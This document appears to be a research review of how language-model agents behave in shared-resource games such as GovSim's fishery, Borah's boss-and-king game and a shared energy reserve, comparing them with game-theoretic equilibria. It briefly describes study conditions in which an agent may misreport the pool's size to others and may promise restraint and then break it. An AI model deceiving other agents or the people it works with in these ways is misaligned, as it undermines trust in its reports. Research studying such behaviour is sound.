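In month twelve, leftover fish are worth nothing, so every agent asks for the whole stock. If an agent leaves a tonne in the lake in month eleven, it becomes two tonnes in month twelve, but that agent gets only 0.4 tonnes of them, so it does better to take the tonne in month eleven. The same is true for the other agents, so backward induction predicts that they take all 100 tonnes in month one, or 20 each. At the optimum, each would catch 130 tonnes over the year.

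Groups of several weaker models emptied the lake in the first month, catching an average of 20 tonnes per agent. This match with the theoretical prediction is poor evidence that the agents used backward induction, because five agents that empty a full lake at once will average 20 tonnes whatever their reasons, and these agents did not know when fishing would end.

### If there is no known last month

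Suppose that each agent takes 10 tonnes when the lake is full and asks for everything when it is not. An agent that breaks this rule does best to take all 60 tonnes that the other four leave. It then earns nothing more, because the lake is empty. With a discount factor of d, holding back is worth 10/(1 − d), so restraint is an equilibrium if

10/(1 − d) ≥ 60, or d ≥ 5/6.

If d is simply the chance that fishing continues, a chance of 5/6 means the game lasts six months on average. Six months of restraint bring in 60 tonnes, the same as taking everything now.

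The agents can follow this rule without seeing one another's catches, because the lake returns to 100 tonnes only if the group took no more than 50. If four agents take 10 tonnes each and the fifth takes 11, the next month starts with 98 tonnes, and everyone can tell that somebody took too much. Since the rule depends only on the stock, this is a Markov-perfect equilibrium. As at the pond, knowing who took what wouldn't lower the critical discount factor, because the agents have no way to retaliate once the lake is empty.

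With n agents, each one's share of the sustainable harvest is 50/n tonnes, and a lone violator can take 50 + 50/n tonnes. That is n + 1 times its share, so the critical discount factor is n/(n + 1), or 0.91 for ten agents and 0.99 for a hundred.

Unequal shares make restraint harder to sustain. An agent whose share is s tonnes can grab 50 + s, so it holds back only if its discount factor is at least 50/(50 + s). That threshold is 0.83 for an agent that gets 10 tonnes and 0.91 for one that gets 5. The threshold also depends on how GovSim divides the fish when agents ask for more than the lake holds. If it divided them in proportion to requests, an agent that asked for 100 tonnes while the other four asked for 10 each would get 100/140 of the lake, or about 71 tonnes. This would raise the threshold for an agent with a 10-tonne share from 0.83 to 0.86.

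Asking for everything is an equilibrium at any discount factor. So at 0.9, the theory is consistent with self-interested agents either preserving the lake for good or emptying it in the first month.

Suppose every agent takes 10 tonnes a month *whatever happens*. If the game has no known end and the discount factor is above 5/6, no agent gains by deviating when the lake is full, because losing the fishery would outweigh the larger catch. At a stock of 60 tonnes, however, an agent that follows this rule gets 10 tonnes now and about 4 next month, after which the lake is empty. It would do better to take 20 at once. The agents are therefore in a Nash equilibrium that is not Markov-perfect. In the token pool, unconditional restraint is not even a Nash equilibrium at any discount factor, because the pool refills every round and taking more does no lasting damage.

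### Measuring the deviation gain

These calculations work because the strategies are simple. A language model's strategy is how it responds to thousands of possible histories and conversations, which nobody can write as a formula. But a researcher can still replace one agent with a different one and see whether the replacement earns more.

*Easy as ABCs* (2024) gives the standard definition of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can add more than ε to its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy. In the twelve-month game with a known end, the agents who always take 10 tonnes have an ε of 50 tonnes. The total exploitability, which is the sum of all players' possible gains, is 250 tonnes for this group, although the five agents could not all collect their gains at once.

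*Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) points out that measuring exploitability requires finding only one best reply to what the rest of the population does, not the equilibrium itself.

In large games, even a single best reply can be too hard to compute. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses search and reinforcement learning to look for a good reply. Its estimate converges to the exact value in small games, and in large games the method learned to exploit both weak and strong programs, including an AlphaZero agent, which teaches itself board games. *NashPG* (2025) similarly trains a new opponent from scratch against a fixed strategy when the exact calculation is infeasible. In its two-player games, whatever the opponent wins, the tested strategy loses. In a commons, however, the replacement agent should maximise its own catch, whether or not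 that hurts the others.

For a group like GovSim's, the test could go as follows:

1. Run the original group many times and record the average catch in each seat.
2. Replace one agent with a program that tries different plans, such as grabbing 60 tonnes at once, taking 11 every month, or promising restraint in the chat and then breaking the promise. Leave the other agents' models and instructions as they are.
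3. Pick the plan that earns the most and test it again in new runs. The best of twenty plans probably owes some of its score to luck.
4. Subtract the original agent's average catch from the replacement's.

The other agents have to respond to the cheating as it happens, because replaying their recorded harvests would remove any retaliation and make cheating look more profitable than it is. Some runs should also start from a partly depleted lake, since restraint that is a best reply at 100 tonnes may not be one at 60.

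A clear gain from deviating shows that the group was not in equilibrium. Finding no gain does not prove that it was, because the search may have missed a profitable plan, so the result is a lower bound on the largest possible gain from deviating.

The test also needs enough runs. Suppose the lake survives in half of all runs, so that an agent catches either 120 tonnes or 20. With five runs of the original group and five with the replacement, the standard error of the difference is about 32 tonnes, large enough to hide a substantial gain. Reducing it to 5 tonnes takes about 200 runs of each. Piatti and colleagues used five runs per experiment and estimated that a full twelve-month run cost about $5 with GPT-4o and $30 with GPT-4, at April 2024 prices. Training a replacement over 10,000 runs at $5 each would cost $50,000, so it makes sense to try simple handwritten plans first.

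Piatti and colleagues ran one experiment that comes close to this test. They let four agents harvest together for three months and then added a newcomer that cared only about its own profit, after which the resource survived less often. This shows how well a group withstands a selfish member. A deviation test would also require comparing the newcomer's catch with what an ordinary fifth agent would have caught in its place, and looking for a better plan than the newcomer's.

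### When the agents are copies

The deviation test changes one agent and leaves the other four unchanged. But in GovSim's standard runs, the five agents are copies of the same model with nearly identical instructions. If one copy decides to empty the lake, the others may decide to do the same at the same time.

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a prisoner's dilemma that he sent to twenty people by letter. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. He argued that rational players must all reach the same answer, just as everyone who correctly divides 507 by 13 gets 39, so they will either all cooperate or all defect, and they earn more if they all cooperate. He called players *superrational* if they reason this way and count on one another to do so. But fourteen people defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each.

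Superrational agents would not follow the backward induction above. An agent that alone takes an extra tonne in month eleven gains 1 tonne and loses 0.4 tonnes in month twelve. If all five copies take an extra tonne, the lake has 10 tonnes less in month twelve, so each agent gains 1 tonne and loses 2. Their best common plan is therefore to each take 10 tonnes a month for eleven months and split the full lake in the twelfth, which is the social optimum.

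The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* sets out the main objection, which is that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, even if the other is an exact replica. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the replica does. Binmore, an economist, calls the argument for cooperating the "Symmetry Fallacy". Identical players may well make the same choice, but it doesn't follow that each of them can decide what that choice will be. Hofstadter agrees that no player influences the others, but he considers a player's own conclusion evidence of what the others have concluded. Philosophers still disagree about whether such evidence is a reason to cooperate.

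In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) recalls his mother asking a related moral question: "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" A child can answer that not everybody will, but an agent surrounded by its own copies has less reason to think so. When Piatti and colleagues reminded agents what would happen if everyone took too much, the resource lasted longer.

### Partial similarity

Even agents that run on the same model are rarely exact copies. To be exact copies, they would also need the same numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt, according to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026). GovSim's agents have different names from the start, and their memories diverge as they play.

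Kundu and colleagues define an equilibrium for such cases. An agent considering a new strategy assumes that each of the others will also switch to it with probability b and otherwise keep the old one. The group is in equilibrium if, on that assumption, no agent expects to gain by switching. This is a Nash equilibrium when b = 0, and when b = 1 it requires the agents to follow the best strategy that all of them could share.

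Applied to the lake, the definition shows how much partial similarity could matter. An agent that asks for everything gets 60 tonnes if it is the only one, 35 if one other does the same, and 20 if all five do. Averaging over how many of the others join in gives the expected catch for each b:

| Chance that each other agent does the same (b) | Expected catch from asking for everything | Critical discount factor |
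|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 43.6 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 29.4 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 21.1 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.50 |

If agents know when the game ends and don't discount future harvests, emptying the lake in month eleven stops looking profitable once b reaches about 0.48. Agents who accept this reasoning could therefore preserve the lake until the last month even if they aren't exact copies of each other.

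Large groups need much greater similarity for a firm guarantee. Kundu and colleagues prove that, for n agents, the payoff in any such equilibrium falls short of the best common plan by at most 1 − b^(n−1) of the range of possible payoffs. At b = 0.95, that limit is 19% of the range for five agents but 99% for a hundred, so the guarantee is almost useless for the larger group.

Some language models seem to reason in this way. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at a similarity of 0% and always cooperated once it reached a threshold, usually between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, its highest rate, but never at higher similarities. Cooperation was much harder to achieve in a game with more than two players,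 so these results may not apply to a lake with five players.

It is also unclear how to estimate b in practice. Two agents that agree on 95% of a set of exam questions don't necessarily have a 95% chance of overfishing together. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't account for this difference, and cooperated even when the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses.

### Owners who choose their agents

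We can avoid the philosophical dispute by treating the agents' owners as the players. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) studies two owners who each submit a program to play a prisoner's dilemma. Before choosing whether to cooperate, each program receives a number that indicates how different the two programs are. The owners choose their programs independently, so the analysis needs only ordinary Nash equilibrium.

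In one example, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Each program's owner sets a threshold for it. The program sees the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, and cooperates if that total is no greater than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, the total never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate.

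Suppose one owner lowers the threshold to 0.9 to defect a little more often. Their program now defects 20% of the time, which raises their payoff by 0.2. But the difference between the programs also makes the other program defect 10% of the time, which lowers the first owner's payoff by 0.3, for a net loss of 0.1. A program that cooperates with everyone doesn't deter defection, because the other owner can submit one that always defects and lose nothing.

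Such equilibria can be hard to reach by learning. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks in a more complex version of the game, with the two networks taking turns adapting to each other. Pairs that started from random networks generally ended up defecting. When the networks first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached partial cooperation.

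The right test for GovSim depends on how many agents change at once. If five owners each run an agent on the same model, any owner can rewrite a prompt or switch models without changing the other four agents, so the one-agent deviation test applies even though the agents started as copies. A developer who updates the shared model changes all five at once, so predicting the effect of that update would require replacing all five agents and comparing the group's catch before and after.

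## Experiments with language models in a simulated fishery

Piatti and colleagues ran GovSim in 2024 with fifteen language models by their count, from small open models such as Llama-3-8B to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Groups of copies of the same model managed the lake, the pasture and the polluted river five times each, for 15 runs per model.

### Which groups kept the resource

Only five models kept any resource going for all twelve months, even once:

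| Model | Lake, runs survived | Pasture, runs survived | River, runs survived | Average catch per agent in the lake, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 71 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 56 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 109 |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 49 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 33 |

GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%). Claude-3 Opus succeeded in only one fewer, so the order of the top two means little.

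All three resources follow the same arithmetic, so an agent that calculated its best harvest would take the same amount from each. Claude-3 Opus preserved the pasture in four runs out of five but ruined the river in the first month every time. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the lake is easier because the agents only have to think about fish, whereas the other scenarios involve two quantities, such as sheep and grass. This may be true of GPT-4o, but Claude-3 Opus did better with the pasture than with the lake.

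GPT-4o agents sustained the fishery in every run but caught only 71 tonnes each, compared with the 120 tonnes each would have caught by taking 10 tonnes a month. Agents don't need language or moral training to sustain the fishery. In *Kant-Q* (2026), a group of simple learning programs with a discount factor of 0.9 also sustained it for twelve months. They averaged 113 tonnes each, although 16% of their harvests exceeded an equal share of the sustainable catch.

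### Did the groups that collapsed play the equilibrium?

Most of the other groups emptied the resource in the first month and had an efficiency score of 16.7%. Their members caught an average of 20 units each, which matches the equilibrium in which everyone asks for everything but doesn't show why they took so much.

How the agents divided the fish is more informative. If each of the five agents asks for 100 tonnes, GovSim divides the fish among them randomly, so their catches differ and its equality score (100% when all catches are the same) should average about 90%.

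Llama-3-70B, which scored 88% in the lake, fits this prediction, but Llama-2-70B scored 100% in every run. If its agents had all asked for everything, random division would have given them five equal catches in only about one in 7,000 runs, so they almost certainly asked for 20 tonnes each. That isn't an equilibrium, because an agent that asked for everything while the others asked for 20 would get about 23. Llama-3-8B scored 68%, which is too unequal for all its agents to have asked for everything, so some must have asked for much less than others.

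Even a score near 90% doesn't show that the agents reasoned strategically. If each had asked for 40 tonnes without thinking about the others, the score would be almost the same.

Piatti and colleagues also gave the models separate test questions about the lake. Llama-3-70B correctly calculated the largest sustainable catch every time when it was told to assume that everyone catches the same amount. But when asked only how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount 4% of the time. Claude-3 Haiku got the calculation right in 9% of cases.

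The researchers blame most collapses on the models' inability to work out how greedy harvests affect the group in the long run. This explanation fits Claude-3 Haiku, but Llama-3-70B could do the relevant arithmetic when asked and apparently didn't use it when deciding how much to fish. Across all the models, those that more often chose a sustainable amount on their own also kept the resource going longer (R² = 0.92). But stronger models tend to do better at most things, so this correlation doesn't identify the cause.

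### "What if everyone did this?"

To make the consequences of overfishing easier to see, Piatti and colleagues added a warning to each agent's memory that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, which is 10 tonnes when the lake is full. They call this universalization, after the moral test that asks what would happen if everybody acted the same way.

With the extra sentence, groups lasted four months longer on average and each agent harvested 29 more units. Claude-3 Haiku had emptied the lake in the first month of every run without the sentence, but with it the model preserved the lake in all five runs and caught 109 tonnes per agent. Llama-3-70B also preserved the lake every time, but still ruined the pasture in the first month.

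This is good evidence against the strategic explanation of the early collapses. The sentence follows from rules the agents already had and doesn't change anyone's payoff. An agent that had emptied the lake because it expected the others to do so would have little reason to harvest less, unless it took the sentence as a sign that the others would now hold back.

The experiment can't show that moral reasoning made the difference, because the extra sentence also calculates a limit and gives every agent the same number. GPT-4o's harvests suggest that the number matters. The standard instructions include an example in which five fishermen catch 30 tonnes between them, or 6 each, and the lake fills up again. With those instructions, GPT-4o's agents averaged 5.9 tonnes each a month in the lake. With the extra sentence, which named 10 tonnes, they averaged 9.8. They may have followed whichever number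 the instructions gave them. Asking "what if everyone did this?" without stating a limit would help to separate the effect of moral reasoning from the effect of the number.

### Taking away the group chat

Piatti and colleagues then removed the monthly discussion for the four models whose groups had survived most often. The share of harvests above the sustainable level rose from 24% to 45% on average across the three resources. Groups also lasted about a month less, but that difference could be due to chance.

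In the lake scenario, GPT-4o's fishery survived every run with or without the chat, although its share of excessive harvests rose from 0.4% to 32% when the chat was removed. Qwen-110B's fishery lasted longer without the chat (10.2 months) than with it (6.6 months).

Talking can help the agents choose among the game's equilibria even when promises aren't binding, and the transcripts are consistent with this. More than half of the messages were negotiation, mostly about catch limits, and only about 1% made excuses or imposed punishments. The agents therefore didn't rely on frequent threats to restrain one another. They didn't need to in this fishery, because the prospect of an empty lake can be enough to deter a patient agent from overfishing.

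### A greedy newcomer

When a greedy newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the resource survived in 33.3% of runs, compared with 53.3% of ordinary runs. It survived in every lake run but in no pasture or river run.

The newcomer had instructions not to care whether any fish were left in future, which amounts to a discount factor near zero. Restraint in the lake requires a discount factor of at least 5/6. The newcomer's best reply was therefore to take everything at once, however well the others had chosen their strategies, so those collapses don't show that the original four were out of equilibrium.

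A newcomer that followed its instructions exactly would have emptied the lake in its first month, but in five runs it never did. In one run, it began with a large catch and then cut back after talking to the others. The lake therefore survived partly because of the newcomer's own restraint and partly because of the strength of the group's agreement.

Another weakness of the comparison with ordinary runs is that the researchers also told the original four agents in this experiment that they cared about their village and its people, which the standard instructions do not include. *Social Priors* (2026) uses a cleaner design in the same fishery, in which the fifth agent runs on a model trained to be prosocial or antisocial and the other four keep their usual model.

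The published catches also can't show whether the newcomer gained. The average in the pasture is 11.5 units per agent, but five agents must take an average of at least 19 each to ruin a full pasture. The published figure presumably leaves out part of the harvest, perhaps the newcomer's.

### The replication

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake experiments with three runs per model. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o again survived every run, and the weaker models again collapsed within two months. Among the newly added models, DeepSeek-V3 survived every run with 119 tonnes per agent, while GPT-4o-mini collapsed in the first month. With the universalization sentence, GPT-4o-mini reached the full 120 tonnes.

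Survival is a safer measure than catch size here, because some of the reported catches are impossibly high. For several models whose fishery collapsed in the first month, the study reports 26 to 33 tonnes per agent, which is more than five agents could each take from a full lake.

GPT-4o-mini's agents caught exactly 20 tonnes each, so they too seem to have split the whole lake equally. Curvo and colleagues mixed this model with DeepSeek-V3 to see which would influence the other:

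| Group | Lake survived | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | every run | 12 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | a third of runs | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | never | 1 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | never | 1.3 |

In one conversation, a DeepSeek-V3 agent proposed a limit of 10 tonnes, and a GPT-4o-mini agent that had taken 20 tonnes in the first month agreed to keep to it from then on. The stronger agents sometimes took less than their share to let the lake recover.

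These agents responded to overfishing with persuasion, whereas under the rule in the previous section everyone would have emptied the lake as soon as it was not full. Forgiveness saved the fishery, but it can also leave an overfisher better off. Suppose that one agent takes 20 tonnes in the first month while the others take 10 each, and that everyone takes 6 in the second. The lake is then full again, and the overfisher has caught 6 tonnes more than if it had taken 10 in both months. It is unknown whether a DeepSeek-V3 group would forgive a second or third violation.

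Persuasion can also fail. When four GPT-4-turbo agents shared the lake with one GPT-4o-mini agent, the fish stock collapsed in every run, after 3.7 months on average.

### Newer models and unequal power

Most studies of GovSim use models well behind the current best. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, uses GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tests some newer models, including GPT-5, Grok-4.1 and Gemini-3.1-Flash, in a related game. None of the studies discussed here tests the strongest models of autumn 2026, so how those models would behave in such a fishery remains an open question.

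Four agents in Borah's game share a pool of 120 dollars for twelve rounds. They can't talk, and they know how many rounds remain. Whatever they leave in the pool each round doubles, up to 120 dollars. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what the group leaves. When all four have equal power, each can take at most 30 dollars a round.

Agents also earn from what is left in the pool, which makes restraint easier to sustain than in GovSim. Suppose that everyone takes 15, which leaves 60 and refills the pool. An agent that takes 3 more earns 1 but loses 0.75 from its share of the remainder, for a net gain of 0.25. The next pool is 6 smaller, and if the four agents cut their harvests equally to restore it, each loses 0.5, which is more than the first agent gained. Self-interested agents can therefore hold back until the last round, even if they know when it will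 come. In that round, each takes 30. This way, the group earns 80 in each of the first eleven rounds and 40 in the twelfth, or 920 in total.

Llama-3.3-70B's groups earned 920 in all five runs, and GPT-5's averaged 925. These totals are just what the equilibrium path would give, although only the individual harvests could confirm that the agents followed it. (Borah reports that the groups lasted all twelve rounds, so a final grab must not count as a collapse if they did.)

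GPT-4o's groups earned more, 1,052 on average, by taking less than the sustainable amount. The highest possible total, 1,440, requires nobody to take anything. GPT-4o still has a lower efficiency score than GPT-5 (0.81 versus 1.00) because the score counts only what agents take. GPT-4o also left more for a selfish agent to exploit, since taking a little more from a pool that will refill anyway earns 0.25 per extra 3 dollars without reducing later earnings.

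Borah then gave one agent more power. A boss sees what the other three have taken before choosing, but can still take no more than 30. A king also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In a final version, the king can misreport the size of the pool to the others. The table gives the percentage of runs that survived, out of five:

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
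|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Of the other five models, only Gemini-3.1-Flash matched GPT-4o by surviving every run with an ordinary king.

Greed alone doesn't explain the early collapses. If the other three take 15 each, a king can take the remaining 75 and earn 25 once. A king who takes 15 earns 20 and can do so again in the next round. A selfish king who expects the others to keep to 15 should therefore wait until the last round to take everything. In the surviving runs that Borah illustrates, the GPT-4o and o3 kings did roughly this, taking little at first and a large share at the end. GPT-5's groups with a king lasted only 3.8 rounds on average.

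In a test, six of the models, including GPT-5, chose a sustainable strategy over an immediate grab in 92% to 96% of questions about maximising their payoff over several rounds. As with Llama-3-70B in the simulated lake, models that answered correctly in the test did not always follow that strategy in the game.

### Wording and memory

If a model chooses its harvest by calculation, its choices should not change much when the story changes but the arithmetic stays the same. Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house where rubbish accumulates and residents have to sacrifice something to remove it, a game they describe as mathematically equivalent. Eleven models played both games. Three preserved the lake in every run, but eight of the eleven, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B, kept the house liveable in every run.

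Curvo and colleagues suggest loss aversion, a tendency to work harder to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. They also note that the agents discussed taking turns with the rubbish, as people often do with household chores, but never with the fish. A simpler explanation may be that the models tend to name large numbers. Since a large number empties the lake in one game and cleans the house in the other, a model with this tendency would fail the first and pass the second without understanding either.

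Translating the instructions into Japanese had less effect on survival. DeepSeek-V3 still preserved the lake, GPT-4o kept it going for eleven months instead of twelve, and GPT-4o-mini's lake still collapsed in the first month. But DeepSeek-V3's catch fell from 119 to 86 tonnes per agent, so changing the language may affect how well a group uses the lake even when the lake survives.

Instructions about how to reason also affect the agents' results. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim without communication and gave agents the same information under two sets of instructions. Agents told to predict what the others would do and choose the best response, which is close to how game theory describes a player, had a total gain of 207. The total was 400 when agents were told to work out from the situation how the group should divide the task, and then to do their own part.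 Yuan and colleagues argue that copies of the same model that try to predict one another all make the same prediction and react to it in the same way.

Models may also recognise the scenario, because their training data probably include many accounts of the tragedy of the commons, and newer models' data may include descriptions of GovSim itself. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, warn that when a game states its rewards openly, models may retrieve a familiar response from training instead of reasoning about the situation. In their own simulation, agents get no payoff table, so they choose how much effort to put into harvesting and have to infer the consequences from their own and others' results. Models still differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation.

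Hiding the payoffs makes a memorised answer less useful, but it also makes the results harder to compare with theory, because an agent that overharvests may be greedy or may not yet have learned how the resource works.

A simpler check would keep GovSim's rules visible and change the regrowth rate. If the remaining fish increased by half each month instead of doubling, five agents could take only about 6.7 tonnes each from a full lake without shrinking the stock. Agents that had memorised 10 tonnes as the right answer would leave 50 tonnes, which would grow to just 75, and the stock would keep shrinking if they continued to take 10 tonnes each.

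## Experiments that compare language models with a computed equilibrium

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) varied the regrowth rate of a shared resource without changing the agents' instructions. They also calculated what a planner would do and what self-interested users would do under the same rules.

### A shared energy reserve

Four agents, all copies of one model, each manage the electricity supply of one customer. Each customer produces a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needs 10 kWh at night. Even if an agent stores the whole surplus in its own battery, its customer is 2.75 kWh short every night, so the four customers together are 11 kWh short.

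An agent can draw the missing energy from a shared reserve or switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. If the agents request more than the reserve holds, each gets the same fraction of its request. The public grid supplies the rest at a high price.

The reserve holds up to 60 kWh, starts at 30 and regrows by Schaefer's logistic law, so it refills fastest when it is half full. The researchers wanted a resource that works like a fish stock, although real batteries don't behave this way. Wear from heavy use also slightly reduces the reserve's capacity.

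Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instructed each agent to keep its own customer supplied for as long as the run lasted. They warned the agents that drawing the reserve down heavily would lower its capacity for everyone, but didn't ask them to preserve it. The agents could see the reserve's current level and expected refill, but they couldn't talk to each other or see what the others took. They didn't know that each run lasted 24 rounds. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, each ten times in each of six conditions, for 180 runs in all.

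### Demand compared with peak regrowth

The main conditions differ in the ratio of demand to maximum regrowth. Demand is always 11 kWh a round. At a growth rate of 0.917, the reserve regrows by at most 0.917 × 60/4 = 13.75 kWh a round, so the ratio is 0.8. At a growth rate of 0.611, it regrows by at most 9.17 kWh, so the ratio is 1.2. The researchers also tested ratios of 1.0 and 1.1.

With a ratio of 1.2, the agents' combined shortfall is 1.83 kWh more than the reserve can replace in a round. They can avoid depleting the reserve with a small cut in use, about 0.46 kWh per agent each night, or slightly more once the reserve has worn a little. If they let the reserve run empty, it stops regrowing, and each agent is short of the full 2.75 kWh every night.

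The researchers measure depletion by the reserve gap. The reserve regrows fastest at half its current capacity, so in each round they calculate how far it is below that level, as a fraction of the level. The reserve gap is the average of these fractions over all rounds. A reserve that stays at half capacity for 12 rounds and is empty for the other 12 has a gap of 0.5.

### The planner and the self-interested users

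To calculate benchmarks, the researchers had to express the agents' goal as a numerical score. A user loses 1 point for each kWh taken from the grid and half a point for each kWh of demand switched off. A strategy consists of three fixed fractions: the share of the surplus to give to the reserve, the share of flexible demand to switch off, and the share of the remaining shortfall to request.

The planner's benchmark comes from trying these fractions in steps of 0.05, with all four users following the same strategy, and keeping the combination with the highest group payoff.

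The benchmark for self-interested users takes more steps to compute. A program starts with a short list of strategies, calculates what each earns against the others, and finds a mixture that is an equilibrium if users can choose only from that list. It then searches for a strategy outside the list that would earn a single user more, adds any it finds, and solves the game again. It stops when the best new strategy it can find would raise a user's payoff by no more than about 5%.

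With a discount factor of 0.95, the planner and the self-interested users keep the reserve gap at zero in every condition. With a discount factor of 0.90, the planner still keeps it at zero at all four main ratios, but self-interested users deplete the reserve when the ratio is 1.1 or 1.2.

A simplified calculation that ignores wear shows why patience matters so much. Suppose the ratio is 1.2, the reserve is at 30 kWh and each user switches off 0.46 kWh a night. A user who stops economising gains 0.23 points a night, and the reserve lasts another 21 nights. After that, the user has to switch off 2.75 kWh every night, which lowers their score by 1.15 points a night compared with economising. With a nightly discount factor of 0.95, the gains are worth 3.0 points today and the later losses 7.8, so the user does better to keep economising. With a factor of 0.90, the gains are worth 2.0 points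 and the losses 1.3, so the user does better to stop.

### What the groups did

The table gives each model's average reserve gap. The last column was calculated from the experiment's equations for agents that store their whole surplus and then request all they still lack, however low the reserve is.

| Demand ÷ peak regrowth | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Self-interested users, 0.95 | Self-interested users, 0.90 | Never cutting back |
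|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1.2 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 1.2, faster regrowth | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.72 |

In the main test at a ratio of 1.2, the reserve ran empty or nearly empty in 29 of 30 runs. The groups did worse than patient, purely selfish users, who would have preserved the reserve.

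Agents that never cut back would also have preserved the reserve at 0.8 and 1.0, so the successes at those levels are not evidence of restraint. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues included these conditions as controls, to check that nothing in the instructions made the agents drain the reserve when energy was plentiful.

The researchers also repeated the test at 1.2 with the models set to reason longer. Gemini's gap fell from 0.46 to 0.10. GPT's rose from 0.39 to 0.46, which could be due to chance, and Grok's hardly changed.

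### Impatience or habit?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe the groups as behaving like impatient optimisers because the groups' reserve gaps in the main tests resemble those of self-interested users with discount factors of 0.90 to 0.92. They point out that poor planning, a partial understanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern, and they don't claim to have measured a discount factor inside the models.

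The last column of the table suggests an even simpler explanation for Grok, which is that it never cuts back. Its gaps and its demand on the reserve both match those of agents that follow this rule. Over the first 12 rounds, its requests averaged 1.11 times peak regrowth, the same as theirs. In the main tests, this rule and the benchmark at 0.90 produce the same reserve gaps, so those tests can't show whether Grok is impatient or has a habit of never cutting back.

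The test with faster regrowth can distinguish the simple rule from the benchmark. The researchers raised demand to 16.2 kWh in this test to keep the ratio at 1.2. Agents that never cut back would empty the reserve in about ten rounds instead of 14. Because the losses come sooner, even fairly impatient users have a reason to hold back, and the benchmark at 0.90 has a gap of only 0.19. Grok's gap was 0.72, as the simple rule predicts. GPT and Gemini, which had held back somewhat in the main tests, had gaps of 0.63, also far from the benchmark.

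Once the reserve was empty, Grok's agents were 11 kWh short each round, so meeting their full demand over the last ten rounds would have taken about 110 kWh from the grid. They bought only 28 kWh on average over the whole run, so they must have switched off most of their flexible demand after the reserve ran out. Switching off about a quarter as much each round from the start would have preserved the reserve.

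Coordination may also have been part of the problem. An agent that expects the other three never to economise would have to close the whole gap alone. It would then lose 0.92 points a night from the start. If it did nothing, it would lose 1.38 points a night, but only after the reserve ran out some 14 rounds later. Even at a discount factor of 0.95, doing nothing leads to a smaller total discounted loss.

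### How far to trust the benchmark

The benchmark for self-interested users is an approximate equilibrium among fixed strategies, but actual agents have more options. When the reserve is empty, a benchmark user whose strategy is never to switch off demand has to buy 2.75 kWh from the grid every night. An agent that can adapt would instead switch off that demand, at half the cost. Depletion therefore hurts an adaptable agent less, so the benchmark probably overstates how willing selfish users would be to conserve.

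The search for better strategies can also miss some, and the researchers don't claim to have found a Markov-perfect equilibrium. The program also doesn't rule out other equilibria, like the second one in GovSim's lake. The benchmarks assume that the game never ends, but the runs stopped after 24 rounds. This probably mattered little to the agents, because they didn't know when the game would end.

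The experiment compares whole groups with the benchmarks and doesn't measure any agent's deviation gain.

### One harvest from the token pool

A game with a single harvest avoids most of these difficulties because it needs no discount factor and its equilibrium is easy to calculate. Montero-Porras and colleagues tested seven models on the four-user token pool, in which the equilibrium is 18.4 tokens per user and the optimum is 11.5. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each possible answer instead of asking it many times. They switched off extended reasoning in the models that had it.

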